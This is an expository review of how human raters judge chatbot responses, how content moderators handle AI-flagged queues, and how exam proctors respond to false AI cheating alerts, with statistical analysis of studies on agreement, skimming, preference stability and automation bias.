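The researchers estimated gaze time from these movements. The software noted when the pointer entered and left each character, and the researchers added up the times for the characters in a word. They discarded visits shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the pointer was probably just passing over, and visits longer than four seconds, when the rater had probably stopped reading. They added up the remaining visits to get the word's total. If the pointer spends 90 milliseconds on "the" and 310 on "deposit", then returns to "deposit" for 250, the estimate is zero for "the" and 560 milliseconds for "deposit".

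Earlier experiments had found that this technique gives results similar to eye tracking, though mostly with texts of a sentence or two. A mouse is slower than the eye, and several people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down. Some may have skipped text they would have read on an ordinary screen.

To study re-reading, de Langis and colleagues divided each trial into three sections: the prompt, the response the rater chose and the response the rater rejected. They counted a section as read if the rater spent at least a second in it, and as re-read if the rater returned to it after reading another. Raters re-read something in 54% of trials. They went back to the response they chose in 38.4%, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected response in 25.4%. When raters re-read anything, they finished on the response they chose 74.0% of the time.

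The researchers suggest that this last visit is a final check before submitting. If so, raters more often check that their favourite is good than that the other response is bad. But it is unclear whether raters return to a response because they have already picked it, or pick it because the second reading went well. Most raters re-read responses in some of their ten pairs and not in others, and re-reading was no more common when the two responses had similar meanings.

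Raters also skipped an average of about 22 words in the response they rejected, compared with 16 in the one they chose. They rarely skipped the beginning of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially if they later rejected it. This suggests that many raters made up their minds partway through. Deciding early is a sensible way to save effort when a response misunderstands the question in its first line, but raters who do so can miss errors at the end of a response that starts well.

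### Krippendorff's alpha

De Langis and colleagues had no answer key, so they compared the raters with each other. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same choices were assigned to the pairs at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value. The measure works for any number of raters, and on rating scales it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

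A high agreement rate can be no better than chance. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when an assistant should use what it remembers about a person, two annotators checked the test materials and gave the same answer to one question 97.75% of the time. Both answered yes almost every time, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters that corrects for chance, was −0.010. The annotators agreed on the ordinary cases, but this doesn't show whether they could agree on the exceptions.

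PreferRead's alpha was 0.25. If raters choose each response about equally often, the disagreement expected by chance (Dₑ) is 0.5, so the observed disagreement (Dₒ) must be 0.375, and any two raters agree on about 62.5% of response pairs. All three raters then make the same choice on about 44% of pairs and split two to one on the other 56%. If they chose by coin toss, all three would agree on 25%.

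Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended an alpha of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. An alpha of 0.25 is poor by that standard but within the usual range for subjective tasks. Other work with Anthropic's dataset has found similar levels of agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the original labels 63% of the time, and participants in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) did so 56.1% of the time.

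Different situations can produce the same alpha. Raters might all agree on a quarter of the pairs and guess on the rest. Or each pair might have one response that every rater has a 75% chance of choosing. Both give 62.5% agreement and an alpha of 0.25. In the first case, a developer could find the clear pairs and throw out the others. In the second, every label carries some information, and more raters per pair would help.

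### Does skipping lead to mistakes?

De Langis and colleagues compared raters who had agreed about a pair of responses with raters who had disagreed. Re-reading was more common among those who agreed, while looping, or going from one response to the other and back, was more common among those who disagreed. Three other measures differed little or not at all.

| Average | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
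|---|---|---|
| Moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

The first two differences are statistically reliable but small. A simple explanation is that close pairs make people both hesitate and disagree. If so, telling raters not to loop would not improve their judgement. Similarly, careful raters may both re-read more and agree more, in which case making careless raters re-read might achieve little.

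Coverage, the paper's term for the share of words read, did not differ reliably between the two groups. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily make ratings worse. Readers also barely pause on words such as "a" and "the", so 58% coverage is less concerning than it may seem.

But raters can agree and still be wrong. For example, one of two responses about a medicine might be better written but give a dangerous dose in its last sentence. If three raters stop reading before the end and all choose it, they agree perfectly on the wrong response. If one of them had read to the end and chosen the other response, agreement would have fallen. Skipping the endings could therefore cause mistakes without lowering agreement. It might even raise agreement, because raters who read only the openings base their choices on the same text. Training a model on such choices would do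 little to make its endings accurate.

Average coverage also doesn't distinguish harmless skipping from harmful skipping. A rater loses nothing by abandoning a response that is plainly off the subject, but may lose a lot by missing the last paragraph of a good one. To separate the two, researchers could put the same false statement near the start of some responses and near the end of others, then compare how often raters catch it. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of each response. This would probably get people to read further, but researchers would no longer see how they read when left alone.

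A rater who reads a passage may still judge it badly. In one example from PreferRead, a person asks for flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other says the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. A rater lingered on that phrase and then chose the response containing it. The rater may have found it funny, or may have been puzzled by it and preferred the response for another reason.

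### Eye tracking

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory, all with at least a master's degree. Participants read responses from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and could decline prompts they did not feel qualified to judge. They read and rated one response, then the other, and then chose between them. The responses were short, averaging about 58 words.

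The readers' eyes skipped about half of the words, which is close to PreferRead's figure despite the different equipment. Again, much of this skipping is normal, since people can often take in a short word while looking at the one beside it.

The two studies seem to conflict on the other main point. PreferRead's raters skipped more of the response they rejected, while the laboratory readers spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses and looked at their words more often. The laboratory difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Harder vocabulary is unlikely to explain it, because the preferred responses had longer words on average, and longer words take more time to read.

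The studies measured slightly different things, however. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took their "preferred" and "rejected" labels from the original dataset, so a response could count as rejected even if the person reading it liked it better. They also showed one response at a time, so readers couldn't leave a bad response for a better one beside it. People may read awkward or confusing text more slowly when they have to rate it, but stop reading it when they can see an alternative.

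### Reading compared with listening

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts, each with two responses, from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that participants had rated themselves. They assigned some people to read the responses and others to hear a synthetic voice read the same words. Listeners couldn't skim as readers can, because they had to play each recording to the end before they could replay or rate it. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, and each response had about nine ratings in each form.

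Based on average ratings, readers and listeners favoured the same response for 53 of the 100 prompts, a level of agreement that chance could explain. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because the two groups agreed more often when the researchers counted only the prompts with a clearer winner. But whether people read or heard the responses also seems to have changed what they judged. The two groups favoured different responses for 68% of prompts that made sense only with the previous turn in the conversation, and for 35% of prompts that stood on their own. When explaining their choices, listeners more often used the words "user" and "help", while readers more often used "detail" and "response".

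Raters gave longer responses higher ratings whether they read or heard them, but the effect was about 40% larger for text. This may be because listeners have to sit through every extra sentence, while readers can see at a glance that a response is long and take its length as a sign of thoroughness. The study can't isolate the effect of skimming, because hearing a voice differs from reading in many other ways. Both groups also rated the second response slightly higher. PreferRead's raters, who saw the two responses on one screen, did not favour either position.

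Broukhim and colleagues also estimated how many raters a developer needs. They used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves rather than from the raters. For a single person reading text it was 0.24. If r is the value for one rater, the value for the average of k raters is

rₖ = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Three raters would therefore reach about 0.49 and nine about 0.74, but averaging would not remove a preference for longer responses that most of them share.

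### Is there a settled preference to measure?

When raters disagree, they may want different things. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives an example from a related task, in which people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters (alpha) was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Yet individual raters were fairly consistent. When they saw some of the pairs again much later, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings changed by a third of a point or less on average.

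A rater's choice may not reflect a stable preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether a rating reflects any preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question at different times, gave answers so weakly related that they seemed to have no opinion to report. He called such answers non-attitudes. Later researchers found that people also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so their answers change with the wording.

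Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in existing data. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers classed this as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's refusal to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers saw this as a constructed preference because the refusal could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.

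The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had given an identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, based on their own reading of each case. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the figures don't show how common such inconsistency is. Some raters may also have moved the slider by mistake.

For a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer a given prompt. The dataset includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

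Many people rated the two versions of the prompt about reverse-engineering software far apart, but their differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. The averages for the two reactor prompts remained far apart, at 79.6 and 64.7. That gap suggests that the wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction, and adding more raters would not remove it.

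Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They gave each rater an inconsistency score for each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by dividing the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings. A score near 1 means that the person's ratings varied as much within the theme as across all themes. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. To determine the majority's verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them rated the prompt above 50.

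This shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but the 18.6% figure calls for caution. A theme can contain both mild and extreme prompts, so someone who rates a mild one at 20 and an extreme one at 90 gets a high inconsistency score for noticing the difference. The paper's appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of raters voted and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to add the two together, and filtering out the inconsistent raters would by itself flip about 11% of prompts. No one knows the right verdicts, so a flip could be a correction or a new mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

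The paper responds to the objection that the raters were just not paying attention by pointing out that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and that the inconsistency depended on the wording and the type of content. It also accepts that many comparisons, especially those with an obvious difference in quality, probably do reflect stable preferences.

### Swapped choices and changed formats

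Wu tested whether raters would recognise their own choices. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses and sometimes had to explain their choice on the next page. For four of the pairs, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Raters did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps.

One rater had picked an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate". Like the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings, this rater gave a reason that can't have caused the choice.

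The original choice was not necessarily arbitrary. The page showed only one response, and a rater might choose carefully but forget which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred. Some raters wrote reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong. Others may have noticed without saying so, since Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly reported it. The experiment is better evidence about raters' reasons than about their preferences, and developers can't assume that a fluent justification confirms a label.

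Raters' preferences also depend on how they are asked. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge the same pairs of responses from Anthropic's data in two ways, at different times. The students scored each response alone from 1 to 5, and they compared the two responses directly, with the option of having no preference. The scores implied the same preference as the direct comparison only 60% of the time. Two different students making direct comparisons agreed 59% of the time.

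Most of these changes were mild. The student completely reversed their choice in only 12% of cases. In the other 88%, they either made the same choice both times or had no preference on one of the occasions. But most of the pairs that divided people in one format did not divide them in the other. This counts against the idea that a dataset contains a fixed set of ambiguous pairs that a developer could find and remove.

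### Strong and slight preferences

A simpler test is to ask raters the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, so they were unusually well placed to know what they wanted. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

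This is better than it may look, because participants could also answer that the responses were about the same. Someone answering at random would therefore match their earlier choice less than half the time, and some of the 24 mismatches may have been switches to or from a tie rather than reversals. Still, a developer who collects one judgement per pair would train on many labels that the same person might not give again that week.

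The usual explanation for unstable labels is that they come from pairs where the rater has little preference, and the repeat test gives this some support. When participants had first said that one response was much better, they chose it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%). When they had said it was slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 (58.6%). With so few comparisons, the gap of 15 percentage points could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 37 points, and would probably be wider if it accounted for the fact that only ten people made all the judgements.

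Broukhim and colleagues found a similar pattern by having AI models rate the responses too, then grouping the prompts by how far apart the two responses' AI ratings were. A single human rating picked the same winner as the whole panel for 76–78% of prompts where the gap was widest, but only 49–52% where it was narrowest. People therefore probably judge clear differences more consistently than close ones, although the repeat test is too small to establish this.

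Raters can be consistent and still be wrong. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) had both people and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 score sections of 50 research papers twice. The model's two rounds matched more closely than the people's, with a rank correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.89. The paper warns that a model can be this consistent and repeat the same bias every time. The same is true of people, since a rater who always favours longer responses would do very well on a repeat test.

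Developers could keep only the strong preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did when it built and tested its reward model on 291 clear preferences out of 821 judgements. But a reward model may most need to get the close pairs right. Wu trained reward models on data with 30% of the labels deliberately wrong. The models still learned most of what they should when the wrong labels were on the clearest pairs, but almost nothing useful when they were on the closest pairs.

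## Content moderators working through a queue

Unlike chatbot raters, who compare texts written by a model, content moderators mostly judge posts, comments and videos made by people. Software or another user has flagged this material as a possible violation of a platform's rules, so the AI output that moderators check is more often a flag than a text. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes a common division of labour in which software immediately removes posts it classifies as violations with high confidence, while trained people handle less certain flags, users' reports and appeals.

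### Fifteen hundred items a shift

For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India about how they make these decisions, and watched some of them work by screen share. They analysed the decisions as sensemaking, a term from the study of organisations for how people settle on an interpretation of an unclear situation so that they can act. On this view, people usually stop looking once an interpretation seems plausible enough.

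Four processes influenced the moderators' verdicts: identifying patterns, subjective perceptions, knowledge they shared with each other, and process optimisation (working efficiently). Experienced moderators applied what they had learned from one case to later ones. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that plausibility drives the decisions more than consistency does. A moderator's decision about a post may be reasonable but differ from a colleague's, or from the one the same moderator made last week.

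The workload leaves little time for anything more thorough. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or about 19 seconds each (17 with an hour's break). They judged posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, using long guidelines that kept changing. They had to be right at least 95% of the time, which allowed about 75 wrong decisions a shift.

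Under this pressure, moderators chose items they could deal with quickly and left the complicated ones. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), the researchers' account of their study, describes a 28-year-old woman who moderated audio for an Indian platform. She said she would never recommend down-ranking, which makes content less visible without removing it, because it would take time. The researchers saw on her screen that down-ranking took four steps, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. She skipped items flagged for down-ranking, such as impersonations, which often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

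Moderators on some other platforms saved time by removing problematic posts that they could have down-ranked. A moderator avoiding the two extra steps may therefore either leave a post fully visible or delete it. In Klein's model of expert decisions, recognising a situation brings the usual response to mind. These moderators may have recognised the violation but chosen the response that took fewer clicks. If so, teaching them more about the rules would not help much.

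A second moderator worked with software that highlighted suspicious words in yellow. The researchers watched her delete the words without considering the context, such as whether someone was joking. Her supervisor had told her to make sure no highlighted words remained on a profile, so what looks like automation bias may have been her following instructions despite doubting many of the flags. The software also tended to separate items from the conversation around them, so a moderator who wanted to check the context would have had to look for it.

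Over time, moderators reduced the guidelines to a short list of "dos and don'ts" that covered unambiguous violations. Such a list is quick to apply but is little help with a post that is harmful only in context. Moderators also had reasons not to slow down or complain. Many were recent graduates in a weak job market, and a message in one freelancer's work group invited anyone who couldn't meet the targets to leave.

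Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these shortcuts are or how many wrong decisions they cause. The shared screens strengthen the evidence, though, because a moderator might not think to mention that one button takes two more clicks than another. A platform could test the explanation by giving both actions the same number of steps, as Chatterjee and colleagues recommend, and counting how often moderators then down-rank.

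### Volunteers on Reddit

Reddit relies on volunteers to moderate its communities, called subreddits. Flagged posts and comments collect in a moderation queue, along with material that automatic filters have already hidden. For *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 of these volunteers in spring 2025 about how they used the queue. Together, the volunteers moderated more than 400 subreddits, and all but four used the queue.

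Just over half of those who used the queue said they worked straight through it at least some of the time. Some started with the newest items because those conversations were still going on. Others started with the oldest because that seemed fairer, or so that legitimate posts would not stay hidden for long. Some checked users' reports first because they thought these were more likely to reflect a real problem, while others began with posts the software had filtered, in case it had made a mistake.

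A few moderators dealt with the obvious cases first, as the Indian moderators did, but then went back to the rest in order of age and severity. Another advised newcomers to treat reports as smoke alarms and look for clusters, since several reports in one thread probably meant a bigger problem. This moderator used the queue to find where trouble was starting, then went to the thread to deal with it.

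More than 84% of the volunteers at least sometimes left the queue to find more context. They read the surrounding conversation, checked whether the user had a history of trolling, or looked up how the team had handled earlier cases. A moderator of a book subreddit used Google to check whether a cover was real. Newer versions of the queue show some of this information in a side panel, but people who used those versions still went elsewhere for it.

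Volunteers skipped items too, sometimes because they weren't confident about them. One said it was better to wait than to act too fast and regret it. Some left a note for their colleagues when they skipped an item, while others didn't mention doing anything to make sure someone picked it up. Skipping can therefore improve a decision or only delay it. The team may also duplicate work, and nearly three-quarters of respondents had at some point found themselves handling the same report as another moderator.

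People without a quota don't always work more slowly. One volunteer said the queue usually held fewer than 150 items and took less than ten minutes to clear. For a queue of 150, that would be about four seconds an item, much faster than the commercial moderators' pace. Reports on a small or lighthearted subreddit may simply be easy to judge. The interface can also hinder volunteers' decisions, because an item disappears from the queue after the first action, even if the moderator still wants to lock the thread and ban the user.

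The moderators were describing their own work, and Bajpai and Chandrasekharan warn that some may have described what they considered good practice rather than what they actually did. One moderator said that newcomers should always deal with reports from people before those from machines, then described starting with a queue that mixed the two. The commercial and volunteer moderators also differ in pay, country, content and how researchers studied them, so it would be wrong to attribute every contrast between them to the quota.

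### Seeing a false claim twice

Moderators see the same kinds of false claims again and again, and repetition makes claims more believable. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Journalists have reported that some moderators came to accept the conspiracy theories they were reviewing, and former moderators have said the work made them doubt aspects of the Holocaust. But moderators might be unusually resistant to the effect, since their job is to look at content critically.

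Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested this with TaskUs, a company that moderates content for technology firms. In the first experiment, 199 of its moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, took part during their shifts. They first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, chosen at random from a set of 48. After filling in some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of all 48 on a scale from 1 to 6. Half the headlines were true and half were false, in both the 16 and the full 48.

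The moderators rated headlines they had already seen as slightly more accurate than new ones, by 0.10 points (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15). Whether a headline was true made a bigger difference, of 0.66 points. If every rating above the midpoint counts as believing the headline, the moderators believed 45.3% of the new headlines and 48.5% of the repeated ones. Lin and colleagues report this increase of 3.2 percentage points as 7.1%, which is the relative increase.

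Repetition raised the ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount. In signal detection theory, this resembles a change of threshold. The moderators became more willing to accept headlines they had seen before, but not clearly worse at telling true headlines from false ones. A moderator whose threshold shifts this way would let through more false claims.

The second experiment tested a remedy on 239 other moderators. One group again rated the first 16 headlines for interest, while the other rated them for accuracy. Everyone then rated the accuracy of all 48. In the first group, repetition again raised the accuracy ratings of false headlines, by 0.09 points (0.01 to 0.18). Rating accuracy on first viewing reduced this effect by 0.15 points (0.02 to 0.28), enough to remove it. The remedy also worked in surveys of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, where it reduced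 the effect by 0.14 and 0.16 points.

The surveys matter because the second experiment with moderators has a weakness. Fifty of the 289 participants dropped out, and the researchers don't know which group they were in. The accuracy group ended with 105 people and the other with 134. If the software had split the participants evenly, about 40 of the dropouts would have come from the accuracy group and only about 10 from the other. Those who stayed in the accuracy group might then have been more careful to begin with. Lin and colleagues found no sign of uneven dropout in the surveys, and the result for moderators held when they adjusted for differences between the groups, such as education and attention.

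People in the accuracy group also answered the same question twice about the same headlines. Some may have remembered their first answer and repeated it, which would remove the effect of repetition without making them more resistant to false claims elsewhere. To test for this, researchers could ask moderators about accuracy when they first see a headline and later ask a different question, such as whether they would leave the post up.

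It is also uncertain how far the results apply to live moderation. Participants rated headlines rather than enforcing a policy, and the second rating came soon after the first. Moderators decide whether a post breaks a rule. For a rule against medical misinformation, that is close to deciding whether the post is accurate, so the job may already provide some protection. For a rule against nudity or spam, a moderator could see a false claim many times without considering whether it was true. The experiments don't show which of the two rating tasks ordinary moderation resembles more.

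Lin and colleagues suggest occasionally asking moderators to judge the accuracy of what they see, even when their main task is something else. Spending five seconds on this for every tenth item would add only about 12 minutes to a shift of 1,500 items. But unless the employer lowered the target, moderators would have to rush other work to make up the time.

### Explanations that save time

A platform could have its software explain each flag instead of adding a question. Calabrese and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 25 experienced Snapchat moderators. Each moderator judged three sets of 800 short text posts from a research dataset on hate speech.

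With one set, moderators saw only the post. With another, they also saw the paragraph of the policy that the post supposedly broke. The researchers call this a generic explanation, since it would be the same for any post that broke the rule. With the third set, moderators saw a structured explanation, in which coloured tags marked the relevant words in the post. If a post compared a nationality to parasites, one tag would mark the nationality as the target and another would mark the comparison as dehumanising. Moderators saw the three sets in different orders.

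Models at the time were too unreliable at producing structured explanations, so the researchers used explanations written by people and added errors. In each set, 80% of the posts were hateful with a correct explanation, 10% were hateful with a wrong one, and 10% broke no rule. In one harmless post, a woman quoted an insult to women and told whoever had said it to shut up. The researchers deleted the tag that marked her disagreement, which made the post look like a violation.

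Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. The fastest took less than 7 seconds and the slowest took 45. The estimates in the first row of the table adjust for the length of the post and each moderator's usual speed.

| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Moderators who became faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became slower | 28% | 12% |
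| Said they used it consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Said they looked only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Said they ignored it | 12% | 8% |

Structured explanations cut moderators' review time by 7.4%, which would save about 33 minutes over 1,500 posts. Generic explanations saved no time, which makes sense for people who already know the policy by heart. The effect of structured explanations varied a lot between moderators, and about half worked at much the same speed with or without them. Three moderators slowed down, and all three had seen the structured explanations first, when they were still getting used to posts with unfamiliar slang and topics.

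Neither kind of explanation detectably changed the moderators' accuracy, which ranged from 73% to 92% without explanations. But 90% of the posts broke a rule, so a moderator who had started to accept every flag could still have scored well overall. Calabrese and colleagues therefore also checked the harmless posts and the wrongly explained ones separately, and found no significant change in either group. By this measure, the moderators did not seem to be trusting the tags blindly, and some complained about errors they had spotted. Earlier research had found that wrong explanations could change the minds of crowd workers, who had less experience.

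Another problem with the accuracy figures is that the answer key came from crowd workers, whereas platforms normally treat professional moderators' decisions as correct. When a moderator disagreed with the key, the moderator may have been right. The experiment is good evidence that structured explanations can save time and weaker evidence that they do no harm, but it doesn't suggest that they improve decisions. Moderators said afterwards that in their regular work they were most often unsure because of slang, unknown symbols or missing cultural context, none of which would be explained by a tag on the offensive words.

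### How long hard cases take

Decision times can also help identify the cases people find hard. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked 1,854 US adults, who were not professional moderators, to read a hate-speech policy based on X's. They then saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break the policy. Davidson randomly varied the posts' slurs, swearing, topic, author, replies and number of likes.

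People took about 31% longer when the two posts were equally offensive, with either the same slur in both or no slur in either. When only one post contained a racist slur, people could decide on that basis alone. Otherwise, they had to weigh other features, such as the topic or the replies. Pairs with no slurs took 69% longer than pairs in which one post had a racist slur and the other had none, so shocking language was not what slowed people down.

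Davidson gave the same pairs to six AI models that reason in writing before they answer. All six wrote more when the posts were equally offensive, with increases of 51% to 306%. For individual decisions, the length of a model's reasoning correlated only weakly with the time a person took (0.15 to 0.19). The correlation was much stronger for averages across each combination of slurs (0.85 to 0.93). A single slow decision is therefore weak evidence that a post is hard to judge, since the person may read slowly or have looked away from the screen, but many slow decisions about the same kind of post are better evidence.

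A platform could use this to send human moderators the posts that a model reasons about at length. But Davidson's participants had no quota and had to choose between two posts, while a moderator usually judges one at a time. The task also had no right answers, so the study can't show whether people who took longer decided better. Under a strict target, a quick decision may mean that the post was easy or that the moderator gave up on it.

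If software takes over the easy cases, a target based on the old mix becomes harder to meet. For example, if half the items in a queue are easy and half are hard, the hard ones take 31% longer, and the average is 19.2 seconds, then easy items take about 16.6 seconds and hard ones 21.8. A moderator with only hard items can review about 1,320 in eight hours with the same care, well short of the 1,500 possible with the old mix. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (Mihalache and Szostak, 2025) reports that automation is already leaving moderators with mostly ambiguous cases. For these, moderators often have to open several windows to check the policy or the user's history, which takes more time and makes mistakes more likely.

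In 2026, language models took over about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, 2026). The share that people review may fall by more than 90% for some types of content, though people still usually handle appeals. TikTok is making similar cuts (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

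Meta says that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when they act against violating content, and find 10% more violations. Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) covers both accounts. They could both be true if the systems do better than people on easy posts and worse on hard ones. Suppose people wrongly judge 45 of 900 easy posts and 24 of 100 hard ones, while a model wrongly judges 27 of the easy posts and 33 of the hard ones. The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but over a third more on the hard posts.

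## Exam proctors given false AI alerts

In the experiment with Snapchat moderators, nine posts in ten broke a rule, so a moderator who trusted every flag would have done well. Duolingo, the language-learning company, tested what its exam proctors do when the flag is wrong. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fake cheating alerts to recordings of people who had apparently taken the company's online English exam honestly. The proctors thought the alerts were real. They accepted half of them in the first experiment and 29% in the second, after the company had rewritten the proctors' guidelines.

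### The proctor's task

People take the Duolingo English Test at home, and their scores can affect university admission and visas. According to Duolingo, a proctor reviews a recording of each exam afterwards and can pause it or change its speed. Much of what proctors see is ambiguous, since a candidate who looks away from the screen may be thinking or reading a hidden note. Candidates given a verdict of "Rules Broken" don't receive a certified score, and those given "Cheating" are also suspended, according to another Duolingo post.

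Duolingo's job advertisement *Proctor* describes contract work with an expected range of review times and a 48-hour limit for processing each test. Proctors refer complex or borderline cases to a second reviewer. But according to the blog TOEFL Resources, about 90% of tests are seen by only one proctor, so most mistakes don't get a second review.

The fake alerts were for copy-typing, or typing out text from another source instead of composing an answer. People type differently when they transcribe, so Duolingo's detector measures how long each key stays down and how much time passes between keys. It wrongly flags about 1% of candidates who aren't copying, but the share of alerts that are wrong can be much higher. Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidates copy and the detector catches 430 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 9,500 others, so 95 of its 525 alerts, or 18%, would be wrong.

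The proctors' job is to find those 95. They are told to treat an alert as preliminary, look for independent evidence of copying in the recording, and reject the alert if they find none.

### Fake alerts among real ones

For each experiment, Belzak and colleagues randomly chose 170 exam sessions in which the detector had raised no alert, proctors had found no misconduct, and nobody had asked for a second review. A few of these candidates may have copied unnoticed, but probably not many. The researchers gave each session a fake alert and mixed it in with the proctors' ordinary work. Each alert pointed to a specific moment in the recording, according to Ortmann Lee's 2026 talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*.

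The first experiment ran from 30 January to 13 February 2025 and the second from 15 to 31 July. The researchers used different sessions in the second experiment, partly so that proctors wouldn't recognise them. They also compared how proctors handled genuine alerts before and after the change in guidelines. The percentages for fake alerts come from a statistical model that allows for some proctors rejecting more alerts than others.

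| Alerts rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, all test-takers | 50% (170 sessions) | 71% (170 sessions) |
| Fake, American, Canadian and French test-takers | 68% (25) | 87% (30) |
| Fake, Chinese test-takers | 18% (28) | 71% (17) |
| Fake, Indian test-takers | 40% (15) | 58% (19) |
| Genuine | 9% | 13% |

According to Ortmann Lee, the same proctors consistently score above 90% on calibration sets, which are monthly sets of cases that Duolingo marks against expert answers. Proctors know that these sets are tests, and the sets presumably cover many kinds of violation, including obvious ones. Proctors could therefore score well on them and still accept half of the false alerts of one kind.

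### The rewritten guidelines

Under the original guidelines, proctors were to look for irregular typing patterns, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. On 28 March 2025, Duolingo removed typing patterns from the list and added external resources, such as a second screen or a sheet of notes. It also told proctors not to uphold an alert if they saw no suspicious behaviour.

The typing criterion was a weak safeguard because the alert was already based on the candidate's typing. A proctor who took uneven typing as confirmation would have counted much the same evidence twice. Eye movements and a visible sheet of notes are closer to independent evidence.

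Rejections of fake alerts rose by 21 percentage points, from 50% to 71%. Ortmann Lee described this in a talk as a 21% increase, but the relative increase is 42%. The new guidelines may not explain all of it, because the two experiments took place five months apart and used different recordings. Belzak and colleagues acknowledge that something else could have changed in between. Giving the new guidelines to half of the proctors while the others kept the old ones would have shown how much of the increase was due to the guidelines.

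Proctors also rejected more of the genuine alerts, 13% instead of 9%. Belzak and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which proctors protect more honest candidates but let more cheats through. They also point out that nobody knows which of the genuine alerts were correct. If the extra rejections were all of wrong alerts, the new guidelines may have let no more cheats through. Suppose that 18% of genuine alerts were wrong, as in the example above. Proctors who rejected half of the wrong alerts and none of the correct ones would reject 9% of all genuine alerts. If they began rejecting 71% of the wrong ones, they would reject 13%, and these are the two rates that Duolingo observed.

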